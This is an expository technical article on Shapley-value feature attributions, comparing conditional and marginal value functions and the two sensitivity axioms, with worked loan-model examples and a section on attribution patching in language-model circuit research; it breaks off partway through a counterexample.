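# Conditional and marginal feature attributions, and the sensitivity axiom

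## Feature attributions and the two ways to leave a feature out

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing that output among the model's inputs (its "features"), giving each one a number. For a model that scores loan applications, one applicant's attribution might credit 30 points to income and take off 10 for spending. Lenders, hospitals and fraud investigators want attributions because many of their models are too complicated to explain by reading the parameters. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) call the Shapley value the de facto standard for tabular data. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players.

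Calculating Shapley values requires deciding what the model would output if some of its inputs were unknown. Two conventions are common. Conditional attribution fills in the unknown inputs with values that fit the known ones. For example, an applicant with a high income probably spends a lot too. Marginal attribution fills them in with values from the whole population, regardless of the known inputs. When inputs are correlated, the two methods give different results, sometimes even with opposite signs. Researchers have argued about which to use since at least 2019, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) still describes the question as unsettled. Much of the argument concerns sensitivity, which is roughly the requirement that an input gets credit if and only if it affects the output.

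### Dividing a loan score

The model is a function f of n features. Let x be the input to explain, here one applicant's details, and let X be an applicant drawn at random from the data. An attribution gives each feature i a number φ_i, and these numbers add up to f(x) minus a baseline output. The baseline can be the output for one reference input or the average output E[f(X)], which Lundberg and Lee (2017) call the base value in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

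The choice of baseline matters even for very simple models. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that has gender among its inputs. With a baseline of all zeros, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, although both versions of the model give every person the same output.

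Now take a made-up lender. Its model has two features, income and monthly spending, each either high (1) or low (0), and the score is

f = 20 + 60 × income − 20 × spending.

In the lender's ten past applications, people with high incomes mostly spend a lot and people with low incomes mostly don't:

| Income | Spending | Number of applicants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4 | 60 |
| High | Low | 1 | 80 |
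| Low | High | 1 | 0 |
| Low | Low | 4 | 20 |

The average score is 40. An applicant with high income and high spending scores 60, so there are 20 points to divide between the two features.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, published his rule in 1953 for games in which players gain by cooperating. Chen and colleagues explain it through a company. Let v(S) be the day's profit when the set S of employees turns up. What employee i adds depends on who is already there. So imagine the employees arriving one at a time, note how much the profit rises when i walks in, and average that rise over all possible orders of arrival. As a formula:

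φ_i = Σ_S ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of players that leaves out i, including the empty set ∅, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: there are |S|! ways to arrange the early arrivals and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the people still to come. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write out the case of three players, where the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each other player alone and 1/3 for the other two together. With two players there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

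φ_1 = ½ (v({1}) − v(∅)) + ½ (v({1,2}) − v({2}))

φ_2 = ½ (v({2}) − v(∅)) + ½ (v({1,2}) − v({1}))

The two lines sum to v({1,2}) − v(∅) because the other terms cancel, so the shares always add up to the whole gain. This property is called completeness, or efficiency.

Applied to a model, the rule treats features as players and v(S) as the model's output when only the features in S are known. This output is f(x) when every feature is known and the baseline output when none is. Shapley proved that no other rule meets a short list of axioms, and people who recommend Shapley values for explaining models often cite the proof. But the proof takes v as given. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) lists several published methods that all apply Shapley's idea, each with its own v, and give very different attributions.

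### What a model outputs when inputs are missing

A company still earns something when half its staff stay at home, but a loan model whose formula includes spending cannot compute an output without a value for it. Lundberg and Lee note that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values. Someone therefore has to supply a value function, a rule v(S) that extends the model to partial inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution.

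Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, and these methods use many different rules for doing so. Some set the missing features to zero, turn part of an image grey, or blur it. Others train a separate model for every subset of features. This avoids having to fill the empty slot, but the partial outputs then come from models other than the one that made the decision. Covert and colleagues also propose that a proper rule must agree with f when all the features are present and must not depend on the values of the features it removes. Blurring fails the second condition because something as large as a mountain is still visible afterwards.

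Three rules matter most for Shapley values. Below, x_S means the applicant's own values for the features in S, and X_rest means a randomly drawn person's values for the remaining features. For example, a loan officer might have an application with the spending line blacked out.

Under the conditional rule, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the officer pulls the files of all past applicants with the same income and averages their scores. The officer doesn't know the applicant's spending, but income is a clue to it, and the average reflects that clue.

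Under the marginal rule, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], the officer copies the spending figure from each past file into the blank line in turn, whatever the income in that file, and runs the model on each result. The average of those scores is v(S). "Unknown" now means something closer to "disconnected", because the applicant's income stays on the form but doesn't affect what goes into the blank. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes this as splicing data points together.

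Under the single-baseline rule, v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest), the officer always copies from the same reference file x′. An "unknown" feature is one set to its reference value.

The lender's ten files show the difference. Suppose the officer knows only that income is high. Five past applicants had high incomes, four with a score of 60 and one with 80, so the conditional v({income}) is their average, 64. The marginal rule doesn't use the fact that high earners mostly spend a lot. Spending is high in five of the ten files and low in the other five, so the spliced forms score 60 half the time and 80 half the time, and the marginal v({income}) is 70. The same arithmetic for spending gives a conditional value of 48 and a marginal value of 30.

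| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 40 | 40 |
| v({income}) | 64 | 70 |
| v({spending}) | 48 | 30 |
| v({income, spending}) | 60 | 60 |
| Attribution to income | +18 | +30 |
| Attribution to spending | +2 | −10 |

The last two rows come from the two-feature formula. For example, the conditional attribution for spending is ½ (48 − 40) + ½ (60 − 64) = 2, and the marginal one is ½ (30 − 40) + ½ (60 − 70) = −10. In each column, the two attributions add up to the 20 points by which the prediction exceeds the baseline.

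Spending gets a conditional attribution of +2, even though high spending never raises the model's score, because high spending is evidence of high income. Four of the five big spenders in the files are also high earners, so an officer who learns only that the applicant spends a lot should raise the expected score from 40 to 48. An officer who already knows the income and then learns about the spending should lower it from 64 to 60. The conditional attribution is the average of these two changes, +8 and −4. In the marginal calculation, high spending lowers the score by 10 points whether it is added before or after income.

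*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the marginal attribution for a linear model as φ_i = β_i (x_i − μ_i), where β_i is the feature's coefficient, x_i its value and μ_i its mean. Here that is 60 × ½ = 30 for income and −20 × ½ = −10 for spending. The formula does not depend on correlations between the features.

Single-baseline attributions depend on the reference file. If the reference is an applicant with low income and low spending, income gets +60 and spending gets −20. If it is a high earner who spends little, income gets 0 and spending gets −20. If the officer repeats the calculation with each of the ten files as the reference and averages the results, income gets +30 and spending gets −10, which are exactly the marginal attributions. Chen and colleagues point out in their 2022 survey of algorithms that a marginal attribution is always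 the average of single-baseline attributions over baselines drawn from the data.

### When the two versions agree

Both rules average f(x_S, x_rest) over all the values the missing features might take, and differ only in how they weight those values. The conditional rule weights them by p(x_rest | x_S), their probability given the known features, and the marginal rule weights them by p(x_rest), their probability in the population. If the features are independent, these probabilities are equal by definition, so both rules give the same v(S) for every S and therefore the same attributions. If the lender's applicants had been spread evenly over the four combinations, half of the high earners would have been big spenders, and both rules would have given 70 for income alone.

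Sarpong and Commey add that the two rules agree only under independence. This is slightly too strong, because a model that gives everyone the same score has the same v under both rules, however its inputs are correlated. But Aas and colleagues are surely right that independent features are very rare in observational data, and when features are dependent there is usually no reason to expect the two rules to match.

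The marginal version came into wide use as a shortcut. Lundberg and Lee defined their attributions, which they named SHAP values, with the conditional expectation, then assumed that the features were independent so that they could approximate it by the marginal one. Aas and colleagues regarded this assumption as a source of error and set out to estimate the conditional expectation properly. In the same year, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the marginal expectation was the right definition and that the proposed improvements made the attributions worse.

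The shortcut was tempting because the marginal rule is easy to carry out. It takes only a model and a table of past cases into which one can paste the applicant's known values. The conditional rule looks just as easy on the lender's ten files, where one keeps the rows that match the applicant on the known features and averages their scores. Sundararajan and Najmi write this out as a general procedure and show how it breaks down. If the data record income and spending to the cent, so that no two people share a value, then once any feature is known, the only matching row is the applicant's own and v(S) equals f(x). The first feature in the order therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model is.

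Practical methods therefore estimate the conditional expectation by other means. Aas and colleagues give more weight to past cases that resemble the applicant, or assume that the data follow a convenient distribution such as the Gaussian. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, use regression. A conditional expectation is the prediction that minimizes expected squared error, so any regression that predicts the model's output from the features in S estimates v(S). Because this requires a new regression for each of up to 2^n subsets, they use TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, which can handle each one without retraining. Whatever the technique, a conditional attribution requires modelling the data in addition to the model being explained, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues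 (2020) observe in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, so an odd-looking attribution can come from either the data modelling or the model itself.

### Names for the two versions

Conditional Shapley values are also called observational or on-manifold Shapley values, and Sundararajan and Najmi call them CES, for conditional expectations Shapley. Marginal Shapley values are also called off-manifold or random-baseline Shapley values. In most papers, "interventional Shapley values" also refers to marginal Shapley values.

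The manifold terms come from Frye and colleagues. The data manifold is the region of input space where real data lie. The conditional rule runs the model only on combinations of values that can occur together, while a spliced record may combine values that no real case would have.

The terms "observational" and "interventional" come from causal inference, where observing that a variable has some value differs from setting it to that value. Seeing a high income on an applicant's form changes what we should expect about their spending, but typing a high income into the form doesn't change the other entries. Janzing and colleagues argue that attribution concerns the second case, because the inputs cause the program's output and intervening on an input means changing a number in the computer. An actual pay rise would be a different intervention, since it would probably change the applicant's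 spending too.

That gap has made "interventional" ambiguous. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses it in the narrow sense of changing the program's inputs, and uses "causal" for attributions that also follow the effects of real-world features on one another. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses "interventional" for both, with the marginal version as the special case in which the features do not affect one another. Chen and colleagues, in the 2022 survey, prefer "marginal" to avoid the ambiguity.

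The term "marginal" is also ambiguous. In statistics, a marginal distribution is the distribution of some variables without regard to the others. When several features are missing, one can draw their values together from a single past case, which preserves the correlations among them, or draw each from a different case, which destroys those correlations as well. Covert and colleagues describe drawing them together as using the "joint marginal distribution". Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call that "marginal" and use "joint-marginal" for drawing each feature separately, so readers have to check a paper's formula to know which method it uses.

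Game theorists use "marginal" as economists do, for the extra amount that one more unit brings. Player i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the difference inside Shapley's formula, and is unrelated to marginal distributions. Every Shapley value, including a conditional attribution, is an average of marginal contributions. In the loan example, the conditional attribution to spending averages two marginal contributions, +8 and −4.

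## Sensitivity: two requirements under one name

In the loan example, spending got +2 or −10 depending on how the officer filled in the blanks. Nobody can look up the true attribution to settle the matter, and experiments help less than one might expect. Suppose someone blacks out the pixels that an attribution ranks highest, and the image classifier's score barely drops. The ranking may be wrong, or the model may be reacting oddly to a damaged photograph unlike anything in its training data. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, could think of no empirical test that avoided this kind of ambiguity, so they proposed axioms that every attribution method ought to satisfy. Two of the axioms share a name:

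- Sensitivity(a): if the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.
- Sensitivity(b): if the model's function does not depend mathematically on a feature, that feature always gets an attribution of zero.

A method that breaks (a) misses a feature that made a difference. A method that breaks (b) credits a feature that cannot make one.

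The shared name is confusing because many authors use it for only one of the two requirements. Janzing and colleagues, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, call (b) "sensitivity" and do not list (a). Game theorists call (b) the dummy or null-player axiom. "Sensitivity" can also mean instability, a defect in which a tiny change to the input produces a large change in the attributions. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) use "input sensitivity" in this sense in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*.

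### How plain gradients break (a)

People who debug linear models often multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. A neural network has no single coefficient per feature, but its gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the current input. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value is therefore a natural first attempt at an attribution.

Sundararajan and colleagues show how it fails with a network of one input:

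f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU(z), a building block of neural networks, is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function f(x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that, much as a lender might award points for income only up to a cap. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. Only x could have raised it, so (a) requires x to have a nonzero attribution. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient and gradient times value are both 0.

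This is called saturation. Sarpong and Commey list raw gradients among the methods that satisfy (a), but the example shows that raw gradients do not.

Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two older methods for explaining image classifiers, break (a) for a different reason. Sundararajan and colleagues use the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) ).

With x₁ fixed at 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1, so x₂ should get a nonzero attribution. Both methods pass a signal back from the output to the inputs, much as an ordinary gradient calculation does, but they discard any negative signal that arrives at a ReLU. Since x₂ enters with a minus sign, the signal arriving at its ReLU is −1, so the methods discard it and x₂ gets zero for every input. The rule removes x₂ because its only effect is to lower the output. Saturation is not the cause, since the ordinary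 gradient gives the correct slope of −1 here.

### Integrated Gradients

The gradient at x = 2 is zero, but on the way from 0 to 2 it was not. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the gradients along the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point in the brackets moves from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope along this path, and the factor in front is the change in feature i. In the saturation example, the point is at 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

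A linear model has a constant slope, so Integrated Gradients gives each feature its coefficient times its distance from the baseline. On the loan model, these attributions therefore match the single-baseline Shapley values.

The guarantee applies to the exact integral, which in practice a computer approximates with an average over m equally spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the right value. Using too few can bring the original problem back. Five points on the way from 0 to 2 fall at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, where the slope is 1 twice and 0 three times, so the computed attribution is 0.8. If the input were 20, all five would fall on the flat part and the attribution would be 0, just as with the plain gradient.

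### Completeness

Such errors are easy to catch because Integrated Gradients has a known total. Like the Shapley value, it satisfies completeness:

Σ_i φ_i = f(x) − f(x′)

This follows from how the output changes along the straight line. At each point, its rate of change is Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∂f/∂x_i, with one term for each feature. Adding up the rate along the whole line gives the total change, f(x) − f(x′), and adding up each term separately gives the attributions. f must be continuous, but it can have kinks like those of a ReLU as long as the line crosses them only at isolated points.

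Completeness has to be defined relative to a baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider requiring the attributions to add up to f(x) itself. A model that outputs 5 for every input depends on no feature, so (b) gives every feature zero, and the attributions cannot add up to 5.

For Integrated Gradients, completeness implies (a). Suppose that only feature i differs between input and baseline, and that the outputs differ. Every other feature has x_j − x′_j = 0, so its attribution is zero. By completeness, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is not zero, so feature i must get all of it.

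Sundararajan and colleagues state the implication for attribution methods in general, but Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this is too broad. The proof relies on unchanged features getting zero, which completeness alone does not guarantee. For example, a rule that gives the whole difference to whichever feature comes first in the alphabet satisfies completeness. But if two applicants differ only in spending, the rule gives all the credit to income and none to spending, which breaks (a). Lundberg and Lee make zero attribution for unchanged features a separate axiom, called missingness. Single-baseline Shapley values satisfy it, since replacing a value with an identical one changes nothing.

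Completeness does not imply (b) either. A rule that splits f(x) − f(x′) equally among the features satisfies completeness and (a), yet it would give an applicant's shoe size as much credit as income even if the model ignored shoe size. A more serious example is the conditional Shapley value, which also satisfies completeness but can credit a feature that the model ignores. Plain gradients satisfy (b), because the slope with respect to an unused feature is always zero, but they violate (a).

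### Vanishing gradients inside language models

Saturation has come up again in research on the inner workings of language models. Much of this work looks for circuits, small sets of components and connections that account for some behaviour, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and not "is". The direct test is activation patching, in which researchers run the model on the sentence, replace one internal value with its counterpart from a contrasting sentence ("The key on the cabinet"), and measure how the output changes. Even GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections to test, so researchers use a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each difference in internal values by a gradient. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) identifies this method as gradient times input under a new name, and as Integrated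 Gradients with a single step.

The shortcut fails wherever the gradient is zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives an extreme case, where a connection's importance is how far patching it moves the model's output distribution from the original. Before any patching, that distance is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every connection scores zero. The paper's method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over five blends of the two sentences' numerical representations. A circuit is faithful if the model still behaves the same way when contrasting values replace everything outside the circuit. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits at least as faithful as those found with a single gradient, and more faithful on many tasks.

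Researchers still use EAP-IG for this reason. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a study of why language models overstate their confidence, uses it because a fully activated neuron can have a near-zero gradient even when it is critical to the output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applies it to five models with two to four billion parameters.

But averaging gradients takes a lot of compute, and it is no longer clearly the best remedy. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that Integrated Gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with eight billion parameters or more. They instead correct the single-gradient estimate using the curvature of the output, which reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared Integrated Gradients,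 using ten backward passes, with RelP, which needs only one. RelP runs that pass on a version of the model with linear approximations in place of its nonlinear parts, and it found smaller and more faithful circuits in almost all settings. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line with a different path, because the output can stay nearly constant along long stretches of the line.

A component's score depends a good deal on the attribution method. Li and Subramani found an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between the scores that EAP-IG and RelP gave the same components on the same examples. The score also depends on the contrasting sentence, just as any attribution depends on its baseline. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that different contrasts for the same task can lead to systematically different circuits.

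### What a zero does not show

Sensitivity(b) requires a method to give zero attribution to any feature the model doesn't use. So if a method satisfies (b) and gives a feature a nonzero attribution, the model must use that feature. But we can't conclude from a zero attribution that the model ignores the feature, because used features can also get zero.

The simplest case is a linear model with a feature at its mean. Suppose the lender records spending in dollars and deducts a fixed number of points for each dollar. An applicant who spends the average amount gets a marginal attribution of β(x − μ) = 0 for spending, however many points the lender deducts per dollar. Janzing and colleagues consider this the right answer, since a feature at its mean doesn't move the score away from its average. It would still be wrong to tell the applicant that the lender ignores spending.

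With a single baseline, the same thing happens whenever a feature equals its baseline value. Sarpong and Commey use the model f = x₁x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½ from a baseline of (0, 0), but gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1 from a baseline of (1, 0). The usual baseline for images is entirely black, so every black pixel gets zero, which Lundstrom and colleagues note is awkward when the picture shows a blackbird.

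A feature can also get zero attribution when its value is far from its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider f = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is the smaller number, so the slope with respect to x₂ is zero and integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit. Shapley values split the credit equally because they average over both orders of raising the features one at a time, and whichever feature is raised second gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer over the other.

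The game-theoretic name for (b) can make it easy to miss that a zero may apply only to the input being explained. In Shapley's axiom, a dummy is a player who adds nothing to any coalition in one game, and each input to the model has its own game. For the applicant with average spending, adding spending to any coalition S leaves the marginal v(S) unchanged, so spending is a dummy in that applicant's game even though the model depends on it. *InstaSHAP* (2025) proposes the term "local dummy" for this and illustrates it with f = cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), where x₁ and x₂ are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The Shapley value of x₁ is zero at x₁ = ¼, where the cosine equals its average of zero, but nonzero at most other values of x₁.

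Even a feature whose marginal attribution is zero for everyone in the data can affect the model's output on that data. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model of two features whose data lie on a ring. The output varies with the first feature, but that feature's marginal Shapley value is zero at every point of the ring. This happens because the marginal calculation also uses the model's outputs off the ring, which were chosen to cancel the effect. Scientists who average the absolute marginal Shapley values over a dataset and drop the features with small averages could therefore drop a feature that affects the output.

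They also prove that if a feature's marginal Shapley value is zero at every combination of values that the features can take individually, whether or not the combination occurs in the data, then the model does not depend on that feature anywhere among those combinations. An analyst can apply a version of this test by shuffling each column of the data table separately, then computing and averaging the attributions.

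### Why accept the axioms?

The case for (a) rests on how people ordinarily assign blame. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. If two applications differ only in income and only one succeeds, income made the difference, and an explanation that gives it no credit leaves out the one relevant fact.

A critic can reply that this assumes a particular question. Someone with an income above the lender's cap may instead want to know whether earning a little more would help. It would not, so the gradient of zero is the correct answer, even though gradients violate (a). Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that one method cannot answer both questions, because completeness contradicts a local version of (b), in which a feature gets zero if the model does not depend on it near the input. For example, the capped function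 does not depend on x near x = 2, so the local rule requires an attribution of 0, while completeness requires 1.

Another objection is that (a) is a weak requirement. It applies only when the input and baseline differ in a single feature, whereas a photograph differs from a black image in nearly every pixel. Even then, it requires only a nonzero attribution, so a method could satisfy it with an attribution of the wrong size or sign. Completeness is the stronger requirement, and the argument for it is more practical. When people use a score as a quantity, as an insurer does in setting a premium, they want an explanation that accounts for the whole amount.

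Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness and (b) "overly restrictive" when taken together. If a model depends on feature j alone, the two axioms require that feature j get f(x_j) − f(x′_j) and every other feature get zero. Adding linearity (the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their attributions) means that, for smooth models, every such method gives the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a further continuity assumption, the remainder is small when the model is close to linear. The result for one-feature models does not seem like a reason to object to the axioms, since it is hard to think of another answer anyone would want. The second result is more useful as a warning that methods satisfying these axioms may agree on nearly linear models simply because the axioms require it.

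Sensitivity(b) is compelling only if the purpose is to find out what the model computes. An auditor who asks whether a lender's model uses gender needs an attribution that is zero if the model doesn't use it, and a programmer tracing a bad prediction would waste time on an input that the program never reads. But someone who wants to know which facts about an applicant are informative about the score may want to credit a feature that the model doesn't use, if it is correlated with one that the model does use.

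## Why conditional attributions credit features the model does not use

The lender's formula contains spending, but a conditional attribution can also credit a feature that does not appear in the formula. Janzing and colleagues object to the conditional rule for this reason, as do Sundararajan and Najmi.

### A feature that copies another

Janzing and colleagues give a minimal example, in which the model outputs the first of its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Each input is 0 or 1 with probability ½, and the two are always equal in the data. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is ½, which leaves ½ to divide between the features.

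| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | ½ | ½ |
| v({1}) | 1 | 1 |
| v({2}) | 1 | ½ |
| v({1, 2}) | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution to x₁ | ¼ | ½ |
| Attribution to x₂ | ¼ | 0 |

The two columns differ only in v({2}). If x₂ is 1, x₁ must also be 1, so the conditional expectation of the output rises to 1. Whichever feature comes first therefore adds ½, the other adds nothing, and each gets an average of ¼. The marginal rule sets x₂ to 1 but leaves x₁ unchanged in each record. Because x₁ is still 0 in half of the records, the average output stays at ½.

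Janzing and colleagues state as a lemma that a nonzero conditional attribution does not imply that the model depends on the feature. The attributions add up to the same total under the conditional and marginal rules, so any credit given to x₂ is subtracted from the credit given to x₁, the only feature the model uses.

Conditional attributions can credit a feature that adds nothing to what we already know from the other features. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. A feature is functionally null if changing it never changes the model's output, and conditionally null if it carries no information about the outcome beyond what the other features carry. In Janzing's example, x₂ is null in both senses but still gets as much credit as x₁.

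The credit comes from the ordering in which x₂ is revealed before x₁. Raskutti and colleagues describe the same effect in Shapley values that divide up a model's predictive accuracy. In their example, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. X₁ helps predict the outcome only when X₃ is unknown, but the Shapley value averages over cases where X₃ is known and cases where it isn't. A conditional attribution likewise mixes the information a feature provides by itself with the information it adds to the other features.

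### The dummy axiom applies to the game

Shapley values provably satisfy the dummy axiom, but they can still credit a feature the model does not use, because the axiom applies to the game v rather than the model f. As Sundararajan and Najmi put it, "there are two functions at work here". The axiom covers only players who add nothing to any coalition. In the conditional column above, adding x₂ to the empty set raises v from ½ to 1, so x₂ is not a dummy in that game and the axiom does not apply to it.

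Janzing and colleagues write the game as a function of two bits, one per feature, where 1 means the feature is known. For the bit patterns 00, 10, 01 and 11, the conditional game takes the values ½, 1, 1 and 1, so it depends on the second bit. The marginal game takes the values ½, 1, ½ and 1, so it depends only on the first bit.

Under the marginal rule, an unused feature is always a dummy. If f does not use feature i, its output is the same whether slot i holds the applicant's own value or someone else's, so v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S). *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) points out that one can therefore leave out every variable that does not appear in the model, which saves a lot of computation.

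Under the conditional rule, v(S) averages the model's output over people who match the applicant on S, and v(S ∪ {i}) averages it over people who also match on i. If feature i is correlated with features that the model does use, those features will usually have different averages in the two groups, and so will the output.

A feature is a dummy in the conditional game only if learning its value never changes the expected output, whichever other features we already know. An unused feature that is independent of all the others meets this condition. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a similar axiom for value functions, which requires a feature to be irrelevant to the value function v if it is irrelevant to both the model's output and the data density. This axiom is weaker than sensitivity(b), whose condition concerns only the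 model.

Conditional attributions still satisfy the Shapley axioms, because every version of the Shapley value satisfies them for its own game, as Chen and colleagues stress in their 2022 survey and Rozenfeld stresses in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024). But citing Shapley's theorem as a guarantee that unused features get zero is a mistake unless the value function carries the property of being unused over from the model to the game.

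### How correlation moves credit

A linear model with two correlated features shows how much credit moves and in which direction. Let X₁ and X₂ be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, and let f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. For normal data, the expected value of X₂ given x₁ is rx₁, and the expected value of X₁ given x₂ is rx₂. The conditional game is therefore

v(∅) = 0

v({1}) = b₁x₁ + r b₂x₁

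v({2}) = b₂x₂ + r b₁x₂

v({1, 2}) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Putting these into the two-feature Shapley formula gives

φ₁ = ½ (b₁x₁ + r b₂x₁) + ½ (b₁x₁ − r b₁x₂) = b₁x₁ + (r/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂)

The first term, b₁x₁, is the marginal attribution. The second term can be read as a transfer between the features, though Rozenfeld, who gives the same formula, finds it difficult to interpret. Feature 1 gains half of r b₂x₁, the part of feature 2's effect that is predictable from x₁, and loses half of r b₁x₂, the part of its own effect that is predictable from x₂. Feature 2's attribution contains the same transfer with the opposite sign, so the total does not change.

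Rozenfeld assumes only the means, the variances and the correlation, but the formula also needs the expected value of each feature, given the other, to be linear in the other. This is true for normal data and for any two features that each take two values, so the formula works for the lender. The applicant with high income and high spending is one standard deviation above average on both, the coefficients per standard deviation are 30 and −10, and the correlation is 0.6. The conditional attributions are 30 + 0.3 × (−10 − 30) = 18 for income and −10 + 0.3 × (30 + 10) = 2 for spending, as before.

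Here are four made-up cases, all with r = 0.8:

| Model | Input (x₁, x₂) | Marginal attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | (1.5, 1) | 0 and 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| x₁ − 3x₂ | (1, 1) | 1 and −3 | −0.6 and −1.4 |
| x₁ + x₂ | (0.5, 2) | 0.5 and 2 | −0.1 and 2.6 |
| 2x₁ − 3x₂ | (1, 1) | 2 and −3 | 0 and −1 |

In the first case the model does not use x₁, yet x₁ gets more credit than x₂. With b₁ = 0 the formula reduces to φ₁ = (r/2) b₂x₁, so x₁ gets more credit the further it is from its mean, and none at the mean. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) is therefore slightly wrong to state that an unused but correlated feature gets a nonzero conditional attribution at every point.

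In the second case, the attribution has the wrong sign as a description of how the model uses x₁. Raising x₁ always raises the output, and x₁ is above average, yet its attribution is −0.6. When x₁ is revealed first, it adds 1 directly, but it also raises the expected value of x₂ to 0.8, which lowers the expected output by 2.4, for a net change of −1.4. When x₁ is revealed second, its expected value given x₂ is already 0.8, so its true value of 1 adds only 0.2. The average of −1.4 and 0.2 is −0.6.

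The sign can reverse even when both coefficients are positive, as in the third case. Given the high value of x₂, the expected value of x₁ is 1.6. Its actual value is 0.5, which is above the population average but below this expected value.

In the fourth case, the model uses x₁, but x₁ gets an attribution of zero because its direct effect and the transfer cancel. So we cannot tell from a conditional attribution, zero or nonzero, whether the model uses the feature.

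The formula also shows that φ₁ depends on x₂, although the model adds the two effects. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that in a linear model with independent normal features, each attribution depends only on the feature's own value, and contrasts this with the correlated case. For the lender, a high income has a conditional attribution of +18 when the applicant spends a lot and +36 when the applicant spends little. The marginal attribution is +30 for both. A reader who compared the two applicants' conditional attributions might wrongly think that income raises the model's output more for people who spend less.

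With more than two features, credit transfers among all the correlated ones in the same way. Chen and colleagues (2020) simulate the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1). With independent features, the attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, with correlation r, the formula above gives 1, 2 + r/2 and 3 − r/2, so the last two approach 2.5 as r approaches 1.

### Counterexamples from small tables and real data

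Sundararajan and Najmi construct small datasets in which conditional attributions violate properties that one might expect from looking at the model. The first dataset has three possible rows, where ε is a tiny probability:

| Probability | x | y | y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

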